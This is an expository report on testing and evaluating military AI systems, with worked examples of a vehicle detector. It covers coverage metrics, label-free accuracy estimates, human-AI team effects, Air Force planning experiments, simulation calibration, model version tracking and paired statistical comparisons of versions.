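| desert | noon | steep | yes | yes | yes |
| desert | noon | shallow | yes | no | no |
| desert | dusk | steep | yes | no | no |
| desert | dusk | shallow | no | yes | no |
| forest | noon | steep | yes | no | yes |
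| forest | noon | shallow | no | yes | yes |
| forest | dusk | steep | no | yes | no |
| forest | dusk | shallow | no | no | yes |

Three conditions form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 two-way combinations. The training data contain nine of them, so their two-way coverage is 75%. Forest at dusk, forest at a shallow angle, and dusk at a shallow angle are missing. The test data contain all 12 with only four of the eight kinds of image. The method's main attraction is that it needs so few cases. For a fixed number of values per condition, the number of cases needed to cover every pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions, so testers can cover the pairs among dozens of conditions with a manageable test set.

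The images in use contain nine pairs of conditions. Three of these are missing from the training data, a set difference of 3/9 or 33%, and an evaluator would expect trouble there. The test data include all nine pairs but no pictures of forest at dusk from a shallow angle, which the aircraft will meet in service. The images in use contain four triples, and two of these are missing from the test data, a set difference of 50%. A test set that covers every pair can therefore miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

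Some evidence suggests that these gaps predict performance. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) summarises several experiments. A model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while one trained on the north did not get worse in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs found in the south than the southern images covered of those found in the north. On a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model did better on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training than on images with new combinations. In another experiment, developers retrained a model with a few images from the new setting, and got higher accuracy by choosing images that filled coverage gaps than by choosing the same number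 at random.

The California result comes from one pair of regions, which could differ in ways that nobody recorded, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it. The retraining result is more persuasive because random selection provides a comparison.

Coverage also depends on listing the right conditions. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to check the list. They leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real aircraft found). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. The method requires retraining the model once for every combination of interest, which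 takes little compute for a small model but is infeasible for a very large one.

Coverage calculated from a list of conditions cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues for self-driving cars. One measures how much of the intended range of conditions the recorded drives cover. The second measures how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of scenarios, and a low figure means that the catalogue is incomplete. An army could apply the second measure to early flights over a new region. If analysts cannot match many of the images to any listed condition, the list needs revising before anyone calculates coverage from it.

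A deeper limitation of coverage is that it ignores how often a combination appears, so one picture of a forest at dusk scores the same as a thousand. That suits ordinary software, where a fault that depends on a combination often appears the first time the combination occurs. But a learned model needs repeated examples to learn from, and testers need repeated trials to estimate an error rate. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured frequency, in a pilot study with one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. An evaluator can therefore use a frequency measure to find an imbalance, but cannot yet use it to predict whether the imbalance will lower performance.

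Wiesbrock goes further and considers the results of combinatorial testing invalid without statistical information about the target environment. This is a fair criticism of success rates. If version A passes 90% of the cases in a covering test set, the 90% is not an estimate of how the system will perform for the army, because the designer chose the proportions of cases to keep the number of tests small. But Wiesbrock is stricter than necessary in requiring representative test sets, since testers can oversample rare combinations and reweight the results.

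European aviation appears to be moving towards requiring both properties. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) quotes an anticipated rule from the regulator EASA that would require test data to cover the whole range of conditions a system is designed for, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) turns this into a procedure and applies it to simulated near-collisions in the air. The assessor first checks whether the data reflect the expected distribution and adds data if they do not. The assessor looks for missing combinations only after this step, because new data would change the mix and invalidate an earlier check. The two goals still compete, since every rare case added for completeness makes the set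 less representative, but recording the shares and reweighting resolves the conflict.

### Adequacy measures and access to training data

The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to define what counts as an adequate test, and offers two measures as examples. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how similar they are to the training data. The other is effectively combinatorial coverage, though the manual does not use that term. It compares a dataset with the operational environment to see which interactions between features are present or absent.

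Both measures are easy to calculate for the table of eight kinds of image. Three of the 12 pairs in the test data, or 25%, never occur in the training data, so the test requires some generalisation. None of the nine pairs in use is missing from the test data. The manual sets no pass mark for either measure, and the best value for the first is not obvious. A model could score well by memorising if the test set were almost identical to the training data, but if the two had nothing in common, the testers would not learn how the model performs in familiar conditions, where it may spend most of its service life.

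The manual requires the independent test dataset to be operationally representative and also to contain new kinds of example that show how robust the model is. A single percentage over such a mixture is hard to interpret. If 200 of the 1,000 images were included because they are unusual, the testers should score them separately or weight them by how often such images will occur in use.

Testers can calculate the first measure only if they know what the model learned from. The manual therefore makes programme managers responsible for giving operational testers access to the training data, the accompanying metadata and the model's technical specifications, and tells test organisations to help get this access into the contracts. If a contract leaves it out, the developer may own the data and have no reason to share it.

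With access to the training data, a tester can find the system's weak spots before running any tests. In the example, all three pairs missing from training occur in use, so the tester would collect extra images of forests at dusk and from shallow angles. The tester can also look for leaks between the training and test sets. The manual forbids the independent test set from sharing any instance with the training data, but a photograph of the same truck taken a second later counts as a different instance, and only someone who has both sets can spot it. The tester can also report separate success rates for combinations the model has seen and those it has not. If these are 95% and 70%, the 70% rate matters more to a buyer who plans to use the system somewhere new.

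Access might also reduce the number of tests needed, but this is still an open question. Freeman, Wach and colleagues (2023) hypothesise in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* that testers need fewer samples if they have the model, fewer again if they have its algorithm and training data, and fewer still if they have the engineering models of the whole system. If so, a programme could weigh the price of data rights against the cost of testing. The researchers built a framework and two trial tasks, one of which was following players in a football video, but left measuring any saving to future work. Until someone measures it, a buyer can justify paying for the data because testers can use them to choose where to test, but should not cut the test budget in return.

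### Estimating accuracy without labels

When a system is deployed somewhere new, it collects images immediately, but the correct labels come later, if at all. Evaluators would therefore find it convenient to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images. Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these confidences. If the average is 80%, the evaluator predicts that the classifier will be right 80% of the time.

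In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles that performed poorly when conditions changed. It did well with data from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was about 90%. An evaluator who relied on that confidence would have overestimated its accuracy by about 65 percentage points. Simpson blamed the training data.

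The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the test does not show which change made the results worse, though people usually tell it as a story about the angle. The figures are also an official's spoken estimates, given without the number of trials. Still, the case is a useful warning against borrowing a list of important conditions from another system, because the maximum viewing angle made no measurable difference in the satellite experiment that Lanus and Freeman describe.

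A more careful method, average thresholded confidence, uses the labelled test set to correct for confidence scores that are generally too high. If the model was right on 93% of the test images, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 93% of those images exceed, say 0.7. If only 80% of the new images exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 80%. This tends to work when the new images are harder versions of the old ones, with more blur or haze, because confidence then falls along with accuracy. It fails when the model gives wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images.

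Evaluators can also compare two separately trained models. When the two give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the images, their average error rate is at least 10%. This method gives no upper limit on the error rate, because two models trained on the same desert pictures may both label a snow-covered tank as a rock.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses coverage to try to anticipate classification errors. Metric learning maps the data into a new space where different classes lie further apart, and coverage measures anticipate errors better in that space. An evaluator can use a coverage gap to decide which images to check first, even when the gap predicts the exact success rate poorly.

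No method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled images can work for every shift. If an opponent replaces half of its tanks with inflatable decoys that look the same from the air, the model's accuracy drops, but the images do not change. The model's answers, its confidence, its agreement with a second model and any measure of coverage therefore stay the same too. An evaluator who uses such a method has to assume something about how an object's appearance relates to what it is in the new place, and cannot confirm that assumption from the unlabelled images.

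A further problem is that the army's detector assigns confidence only to the vehicles it reports, not to those it misses. Average confidence could therefore at best estimate how many of its reports are correct, but the army's requirement is about the share of real vehicles it finds.

Labelling a small sample from the new conditions often takes less effort than arguing about these assumptions. If the Air Force had checked 20 independent pictures from the second sensor, it would have found about five correct answers. A program that is right 90% of the time would get ten or fewer correct in less than one in 100,000 such samples. Smaller drops in performance require larger samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that version A finds 85.5% of vehicles instead of 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the testers would need to label roughly 300 vehicles from the new region, and someone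 would have to find those vehicles without the detector's help.

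## From a model's score to the performance of the whole system

The army wants its commanders to learn about enemy vehicles in time to act, and the detector does only part of that job. After it reports a vehicle, an operator has to accept the report, and someone has to act before the vehicle drives away. Either step can fail even when the model has found the vehicle.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose version A keeps its 93% detection rate once engineers have installed it on the aircraft. Operators accept 85% of its correct reports, and the army acts in time on 90% of the reports they accept. If the steps are independent, the success rate of the whole chain is

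0.93 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.71.

Of 1,000 vehicles, the detector reports 930, operators accept about 790 of those reports, and the army acts in time on about 711. The detector misses 70 vehicles, while operators fail to accept about 140 correct reports, twice as many. A perfect detector would raise the share of vehicles acted on in time from about 71% to 76.5%. Training operators to accept 91% of correct reports would raise it by about as much and may be much cheaper.

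Improving the model's score can make the final result worse. Suppose engineers lower the confidence threshold, and the detector now finds 97% of vehicles but also reports many more rocks and sheds as vehicles. If the false alarms make operators warier and they now accept only 78% of correct reports, the chain's success rate falls to 68%. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. It advises programme offices to keep revising their measures together with testers and operators.

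Multiplication gives the right answer if success at one step does not change the odds at the next. It also works if testers measured each rate on the cases that got through the previous step, in the right mix of conditions. But images that are hard for the detector are often hard for people too. Suppose operators accept 90% of correct reports in desert and only 61% in forest:

| | Desert | Forest | Test mix (80% desert) | New region (30% desert) |
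|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds | 96% | 81% | 93% | 85.5% |
| Operators accept | 90% | 61% | 85% | 71% |
| Army acts in time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Whole chain | 78% | 44% | 71% | 54% |

A tester who adjusted the detection rate for the new region but kept the 85% acceptance rate would predict 65%, which is 11 points too high.

Operators are also a less effective backup when they tend to miss the same vehicles as the detector. Suppose they search the images themselves and would find 80% of all vehicles without help. If their misses were independent of the detector's, they would find 56 of the 70 vehicles that version A missed, but they would find only 14 if all 70 were in deep shadow, where people find 20% of vehicles.

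Operators are also supposed to reject wrong reports, but experiments suggest that they aren't very good at it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed a 2021 experiment with three decision tasks. On average, people with AI help did better on all three tasks than either unaided people or the AI alone. On one task, they scored 91%, compared with 88% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Yet on all 23 items that the AI got wrong, people with AI help did worse than people working alone. Evaluators therefore should not assume that human reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, because the AI's mistakes also affect the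 reviewers.

### Joining results from separate tests

One organisation usually tests the model and another tests the operators, often months apart. Both tests may be sound, but their results together may not support a conclusion about the whole system. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) states the general principle that good evidence for each of two inferences does not automatically support the inference that combines them.

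Reynolds builds on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of projectibility, which concerns whether a pattern in observed cases justifies a claim about unobserved ones. Every emerald examined so far fits the claim that emeralds are green, but also the claim that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The observations alone are not enough to tell which claim is right. Similarly, if every vehicle in the test images cast a shadow, version A's 930 successes fit both "it finds vehicles" and "it finds vehicles that cast shadows". More images from sunny days would not help distinguish these claims, because they differ only on cloudy days.

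To check a join, Reynolds compares five things on either side of it. The end point of one study should be the starting point of the next. For the detector, the comparison might look like this:

| | Where the model test ends | Where the operator trial starts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | version A on a workstation | compressed version C on the aircraft |
| Population | vehicles in stored images, 80% in desert | vehicles on a training range, all in the open |
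| Conditions | one image at a time | live video from four aircraft |
| Outcome | the box overlaps a vehicle | the report also names the right type of vehicle |
| Period | January | March |

Every row differs, so multiplying 93% by 85% would mean little. Each mismatch also shows what evidence is missing. Engineers can run compressed version C on the 1,000 stored images in an afternoon and rescore the results by vehicle type. Getting operators to review forest images takes longer but, judging by the table above, seems to matter more.

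Reynolds gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when the test supplies the legal texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for its own sources. Both findings could be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit the most important case, because neither study looked for omissions. Real vendors made a similar mistake when they advertised tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

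A join can fail even if all five descriptions match. Suppose testers run versions A and D on the same 1,000 vehicles and show all the correct reports to the same operators. Version A finds 930 vehicles and version D finds 950. Operators accept 85% of the correct reports overall, so multiplication predicts 790 accepted reports for A and 807 for D. But D's extra training has taught it to recognise vehicles from a few visible parts, and operators often distrust those reports. They accept 90% of A's correct reports and 80% of D's, which makes 837 for A and 760 for D. The prediction picked the wrong version. The correct formula keeps track of the version at both steps:

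P(accepted | version) = P(found | version) × P(accepted | found, version).

Testers can make this correction after the trial only if they recorded which version produced each report, not just the overall 85%.

Michael Kane's argument-based theory of validity, from educational testing, arguably covers this already. It treats the use of a test score as a series of inferences and assumptions, each of which needs support, so anyone who applied it fully would also have to defend the joins between studies. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for these joins. But Kane's rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link assumes that the links are connected, which is often untrue when different organisations produce the studies and someone assembles them later.

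This reply defends the comparison's usefulness more than its originality. Usefulness is enough for a defence programme, where a contractor may test the model while a government agency tests the operators. Reynolds demonstrates the method on constructed results, so it is still unknown whether the procedure catches errors that a careful reviewer would miss.

The army can also avoid the joins by testing the complete system directly. If crews fly against 200 vehicles and the army acts in time on 142, the estimate is 71% with a standard error of 3.2 points, and no multiplication is needed. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the direct result takes the place of the chain without confirming it. The estimate applies to the tested version, crews and procedure, and may no longer hold after the model is updated.

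### How an update can make the team worse

Operators learn where a system makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game. Players decided whether objects on a screen were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also pay for a perfect answer, but then earned nothing for that round. Always accepting Marvin's advice earned zero on average, so players made money only by learning where it made mistakes, which might be on objects that were both blue and square.

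After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update removed some errors and added none. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. This group's performance improved. For another group, the updated Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right, which engineers call negative flips. These players did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn the pattern of Marvin's errors.

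The result shows that higher accuracy can hurt a team, but not how often it does. Bansal and colleagues designed a task in which players couldn't become experts and the AI's errors followed a simple rule. An image analyst, by contrast, has expertise and may never have worked out a clear rule for when the detector fails. An analyst without such a rule has less to unlearn after an update, but the team was also getting less benefit from the old version.

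A newer theoretical paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), describes another way a better model can hurt a team, even if the operator has never used the old one. The operator may treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when both rely on much the same information. For example, if a shadow looks like a truck to both the operator and the detector, the operator counts that shadow twice. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI gives the operator more evidence to double-count, and the team's accuracy can fall.

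Operators may not notice when a model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random for each of eight trials. The newer model was much better, finding 76% of the correct matches compared with 54%, and it returned about 20 candidates per search instead of 378. Participants still did no better than chance at telling whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They reported a change 57% of the time when there had been one and 62% of the time when there had not. They did, however, rate the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using.

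Telling operators about an update may not be enough either, because people tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava, then decided whether to accept an updated agent. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. Participants judged updates best when they watched the two agents side by side in the situation where the agents' scores differed most, which helped especially when the update had done harm. For the detector, a short briefing showing the images on which versions A and D differ most would probably be more useful than a notice that D scores 95%.

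Developers can also retrain a model in a way that protects what users have learned. Bansal and colleagues did this by penalizing each new error during training. The resulting updates were more compatible. Modest gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it considerably. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) eased this trade-off by adapting the training to individual users. The improvement was about 20% on average and up to 300% for some users. An army whose operators all share one detector could not easily adapt its training to individuals.

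### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for planning operations in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build the tools, which military staff then used in simulated battles.

In the first experiment, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They made decisions seven times faster with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the machines' errors were on par with human error. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the staff used AI in their second scenario.

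The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes seven software teams and a final comparison between staff working alone and staff using the tools. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated from these figures in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave a much smaller figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. The two officers were evidently measuring different things, so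 neither number should be treated as the result of the whole experiment.

Some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Major General Claude's example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised that share above 90%.

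How much time a tool saves depends on how long people take to check its plans. Suppose it produces ten plans in eight seconds, 70% of them are valid, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three of their own, so the tool saves no time. If the commander needs only one valid plan, the tool does save time, because the officer can stop after finding one, which takes about three minutes on average.

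In the third experiment, in September 2025, the best tool beat the staff on quality too. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people produced in about 19 minutes. Ohlund's Breaking Defense article, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), lists several caveats. The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The vendor of the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

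The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, which favours the tools. It provides little evidence on whether developers had solved the problem with clouds, because the simulation could not fully represent weather and organisers had to add effects such as airfield closures by hand.

Generating plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff produce an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 13 would succeed only 67% of the time. A follow-up experiment in May 2026 began to test the connections between steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how the Air Force linked three tools from different companies to identify objects, match weapons or other capabilities to them, and generate plans. One officer said his team could complete five or six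 tasks in the time it once needed for one. Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way, and he gave no rate of valid plans.

The linked tools could exchange data, but a tool can pass a wrong identification to the next one as easily as a right one. The Air Force also wants to replace individual tools whenever a better one appears. Four suppliers for each of the three functions would give 64 possible combinations, and the results for one would not automatically hold for another.

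### Combining simulation with live trials

Testing every combination in live exercises would be far too expensive, so programmes rely heavily on simulation. A simulator can produce situations that are rare, dangerous or expensive to stage, and repeat them exactly with another version of the system or another crew. A simulator's fidelity is how accurately it represents the system and its surroundings.

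Fidelity comes in many degrees. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that detects people and vehicles in drone video. They use blurred and original footage, a cheap drone and one with a better camera, and video games alongside real combat footage. They want testers to document the fidelity of each source, measure how the sources differ and how this affects performance, and combine them in one body of evidence. Their paper is a proposal and leaves the calculation for AI systems to future work.

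A standard statistical method shows how such a calculation could go. Suppose the army simulates 10,000 encounters with vehicles, and the whole chain succeeds in 71% of them. It also flies 200 live trials with real crews, and recreates each one in the simulator with the same vehicle position, light and flight path:

| | Simulator: success | Simulator: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live: success | 130 | 6 |
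| Live: failure | 18 | 46 |

The live success rate is 136 out of 200, or 68%, and the simulator's rate for the same trials is 74%, which is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from the simulator's 71% for the full set of encounters gives a corrected estimate of 65%. This is lower than the live rate because the 200 flights happened to be slightly easier than the full set, as the simulator's higher rate for them indicates.

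The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the live trials alone. Without the simulator, the army would need roughly 360 flights to be as precise. The correction improves precision because the simulated and real results closely agree in individual cases. If they agreed no more often than chance, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the army would do better to ignore the simulator. Showing that a simulator's average result matches the real average is therefore not enough to validate it.

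Adding all the trials together is a mistake because the simulated trials far outnumber the live ones. The combined success rate is 71% (7,236 of 10,200 trials), with a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but it is still biased upward by the simulator.

The correction holds for conditions like those of the live trials. If no crew flew over snow, nobody knows whether the simulator overstates performance there by 6 points or by 30. An update can also change the correction, since version D may respond differently to computer-generated images. The army can check this by repeating some of the paired flights with version D. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools to testers and contractors, so that each programme would not have to build its own simulator. Each programme would still need live trials of its own system, because a simulator that predicts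 one detector's failures well may not do so for another.

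## How an update changes behaviour, and how to compare versions

A month after the test of version A, the developer releases version B of the detector. B finds 940 of the same 1,000 vehicles, ten more than A, but a gain that small could be luck. B also misses 40 vehicles that A found. Before fielding B, the army needs to know what changed, whether the program on its aircraft is the one that was tested, and whether the 40 new misses matter.

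### How behaviour changes

New training data is the most obvious reason an update changes a model's behaviour. When a developer adds forest images to improve a detector in forests, its results over desert change too, because the same weights produce every answer. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model, because a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

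Compression stores the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on smaller hardware. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Its accuracy barely changed, but 265 of its 9,000 answers were different. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), five compressed language models lost at most 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, but the kinds of mistakes they made changed. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression mostly hurt performance on cases where the full model was already unsure. If the detector behaves the same way, it will start missing the faintest vehicles first.

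A system built around a language model can change even when the model's weights don't, for example through a change to its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested every pairing of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks, some with missing information, in 20,160 runs. How often an agent asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. Replacing a single tool can have similar effects. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these effects in systems that search documents by checking which queries get worse results with a different search component.

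Some agents also change themselves by saving notes from earlier tasks. The agents in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gave more variable results, and did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the tasks. They kept saving advice to use a programming interface that their environment did not support. Two identical copies of such an agent can be different versions a week later.

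Finally, a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change any of this without telling the customer.

### Equal scores, different models

Even if version B had scored exactly 93%, like version A, the two could perform very differently in snow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. The process doesn't select among these models, so chance determines which one the developer gets. The models may have learned different ways to recognise a truck that all work on familiar images but don't all work on unfamiliar ones.

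The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on harder ones:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strong change in brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
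| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Strong change in contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A model's score on ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting its rank on distorted ones. Changes in brightness did not separate the models as pixelation did, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the ordinary scores.

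A medical example is closer to the army's situation. Ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random seed used in their last training stage. Their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had similar confidence levels on pictures from the familiar cameras but clearly different levels on pictures from the new one.

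This is a separate problem from distribution shift. If the new camera were the only problem, the performance of all ten models should have dropped in the same way. A winter trial of version A is therefore only weak evidence of how version B will perform in snow, even if both score 93% on the usual images, so the tests that the army repeats after each update should include difficult conditions.

Larger image models in the same study were also underspecified. More recent work on language models finds that a small overall gain can hide large changes on individual questions, although successive releases differ in much more than a random seed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of the Qwen model the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions (15.3%) improving and 254 (12.7%) getting worse by Cacioli's criterion. That criterion is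 generous, because it counts a move from five right answers in ten to seven as a change. For a question the model gets right half the time, a change at least that large would happen by luck about half the time. But 84% of the changed questions moved by at least four answers in ten, which would rarely happen by luck.

The newer Qwen model got worse at law and better at physics, so a lawyer who updated because its average score had risen would have got a worse tool for legal work. An update to the Llama model made it better at law and worse at physics. The paper's counts for Llama are inconsistent, so the Qwen figures are a better guide to the size of the effect.

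### Establishing which version was tested

If the army has the model's files, it can identify a version with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Testers hash the weights before the test, and technicians hash the copy on the aircraft before it flies. Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same, so the test record also has to cover the rest of the configuration, including the confidence threshold and the operators' procedure.

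The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to track changes to AI components through data and model versioning. It also tells test organisations to help write contracts that give access to the developer's configuration management network, where the developer records what went into each release. Fielded systems are supposed to be able to return to an earlier version. Keeping the old version also lets testers run it alongside the new one.

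A customer who uses a model over the internet has no model files to hash. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what such customers can find out. They scored nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. The nine model companies were scored on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement of old models, and links between safety evaluations and versions. They averaged 16.4 out of 37 points.

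OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. (Cohere and AI21 could get only 35 points because the two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to them.) Six of the seven hosts met three of four criteria written for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. The individual criteria are more useful to a tester than the totals:

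| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version name that customers can fix | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version tested in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

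General model names cause the most obvious trouble. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, through ten documented releases of the model behind it. A program that requested this name would have received a different model without any change to its own code. Hosts add further differences, such as how much they compress each model, which only Together AI of the seven hosts published.

The situation in the last row of the table is technically avoidable. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later return to the same version.

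The study measured what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changed its models. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence behind them. The study also had no access to system prompts or the rules that route requests between models, which customers cannot see either.

A customer can still send the same 500 prompts every week and compare the answers. If the answers suddenly change by more than their usual variation, something is different. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland measured that variation for two models by changing only the software engine, restarting the system or grouping the inputs differently, and then counting how many answers changed. Testers can attribute differences to another cause only if the differences exceed this baseline. If none of the 500 answers changes, up to about 0.6% of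 similar prompts could still get different answers, and the customer learns little about other kinds of prompt.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Versions A and B ran on the same 1,000 vehicles, so testers can compare them vehicle by vehicle:

| | B finds | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A finds | 890 | 40 |
| A misses | 50 | 20 |

The 890 vehicles that both find and the 20 that both miss contribute nothing to the difference. It depends only on B's gains and losses:

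difference = (gains − losses) / n = (50 − 40) / 1,000 = +1.0 point

standard error = √(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² / n) / n = √(90 − 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.95 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 points. It includes zero, so B may be no better than A. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 90 disagreements were equally likely to favour A or B, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would occur about a third of the time.

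Treating 93% and 94% as results from separate samples would give a standard error of 1.1 points. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with about a quarter fewer vehicles. The reduction is larger when the versions tend to succeed on the same cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half.

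The same method shows how large a test would have to be. If σ² is the variance of the difference on a single vehicle, here 0.09, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

vehicles. For d = 1 point, that is just over 7,000. Even large tests often cannot separate close competitors. On a benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to meet this standard, and six were once he allowed for questions coming from the same subject.

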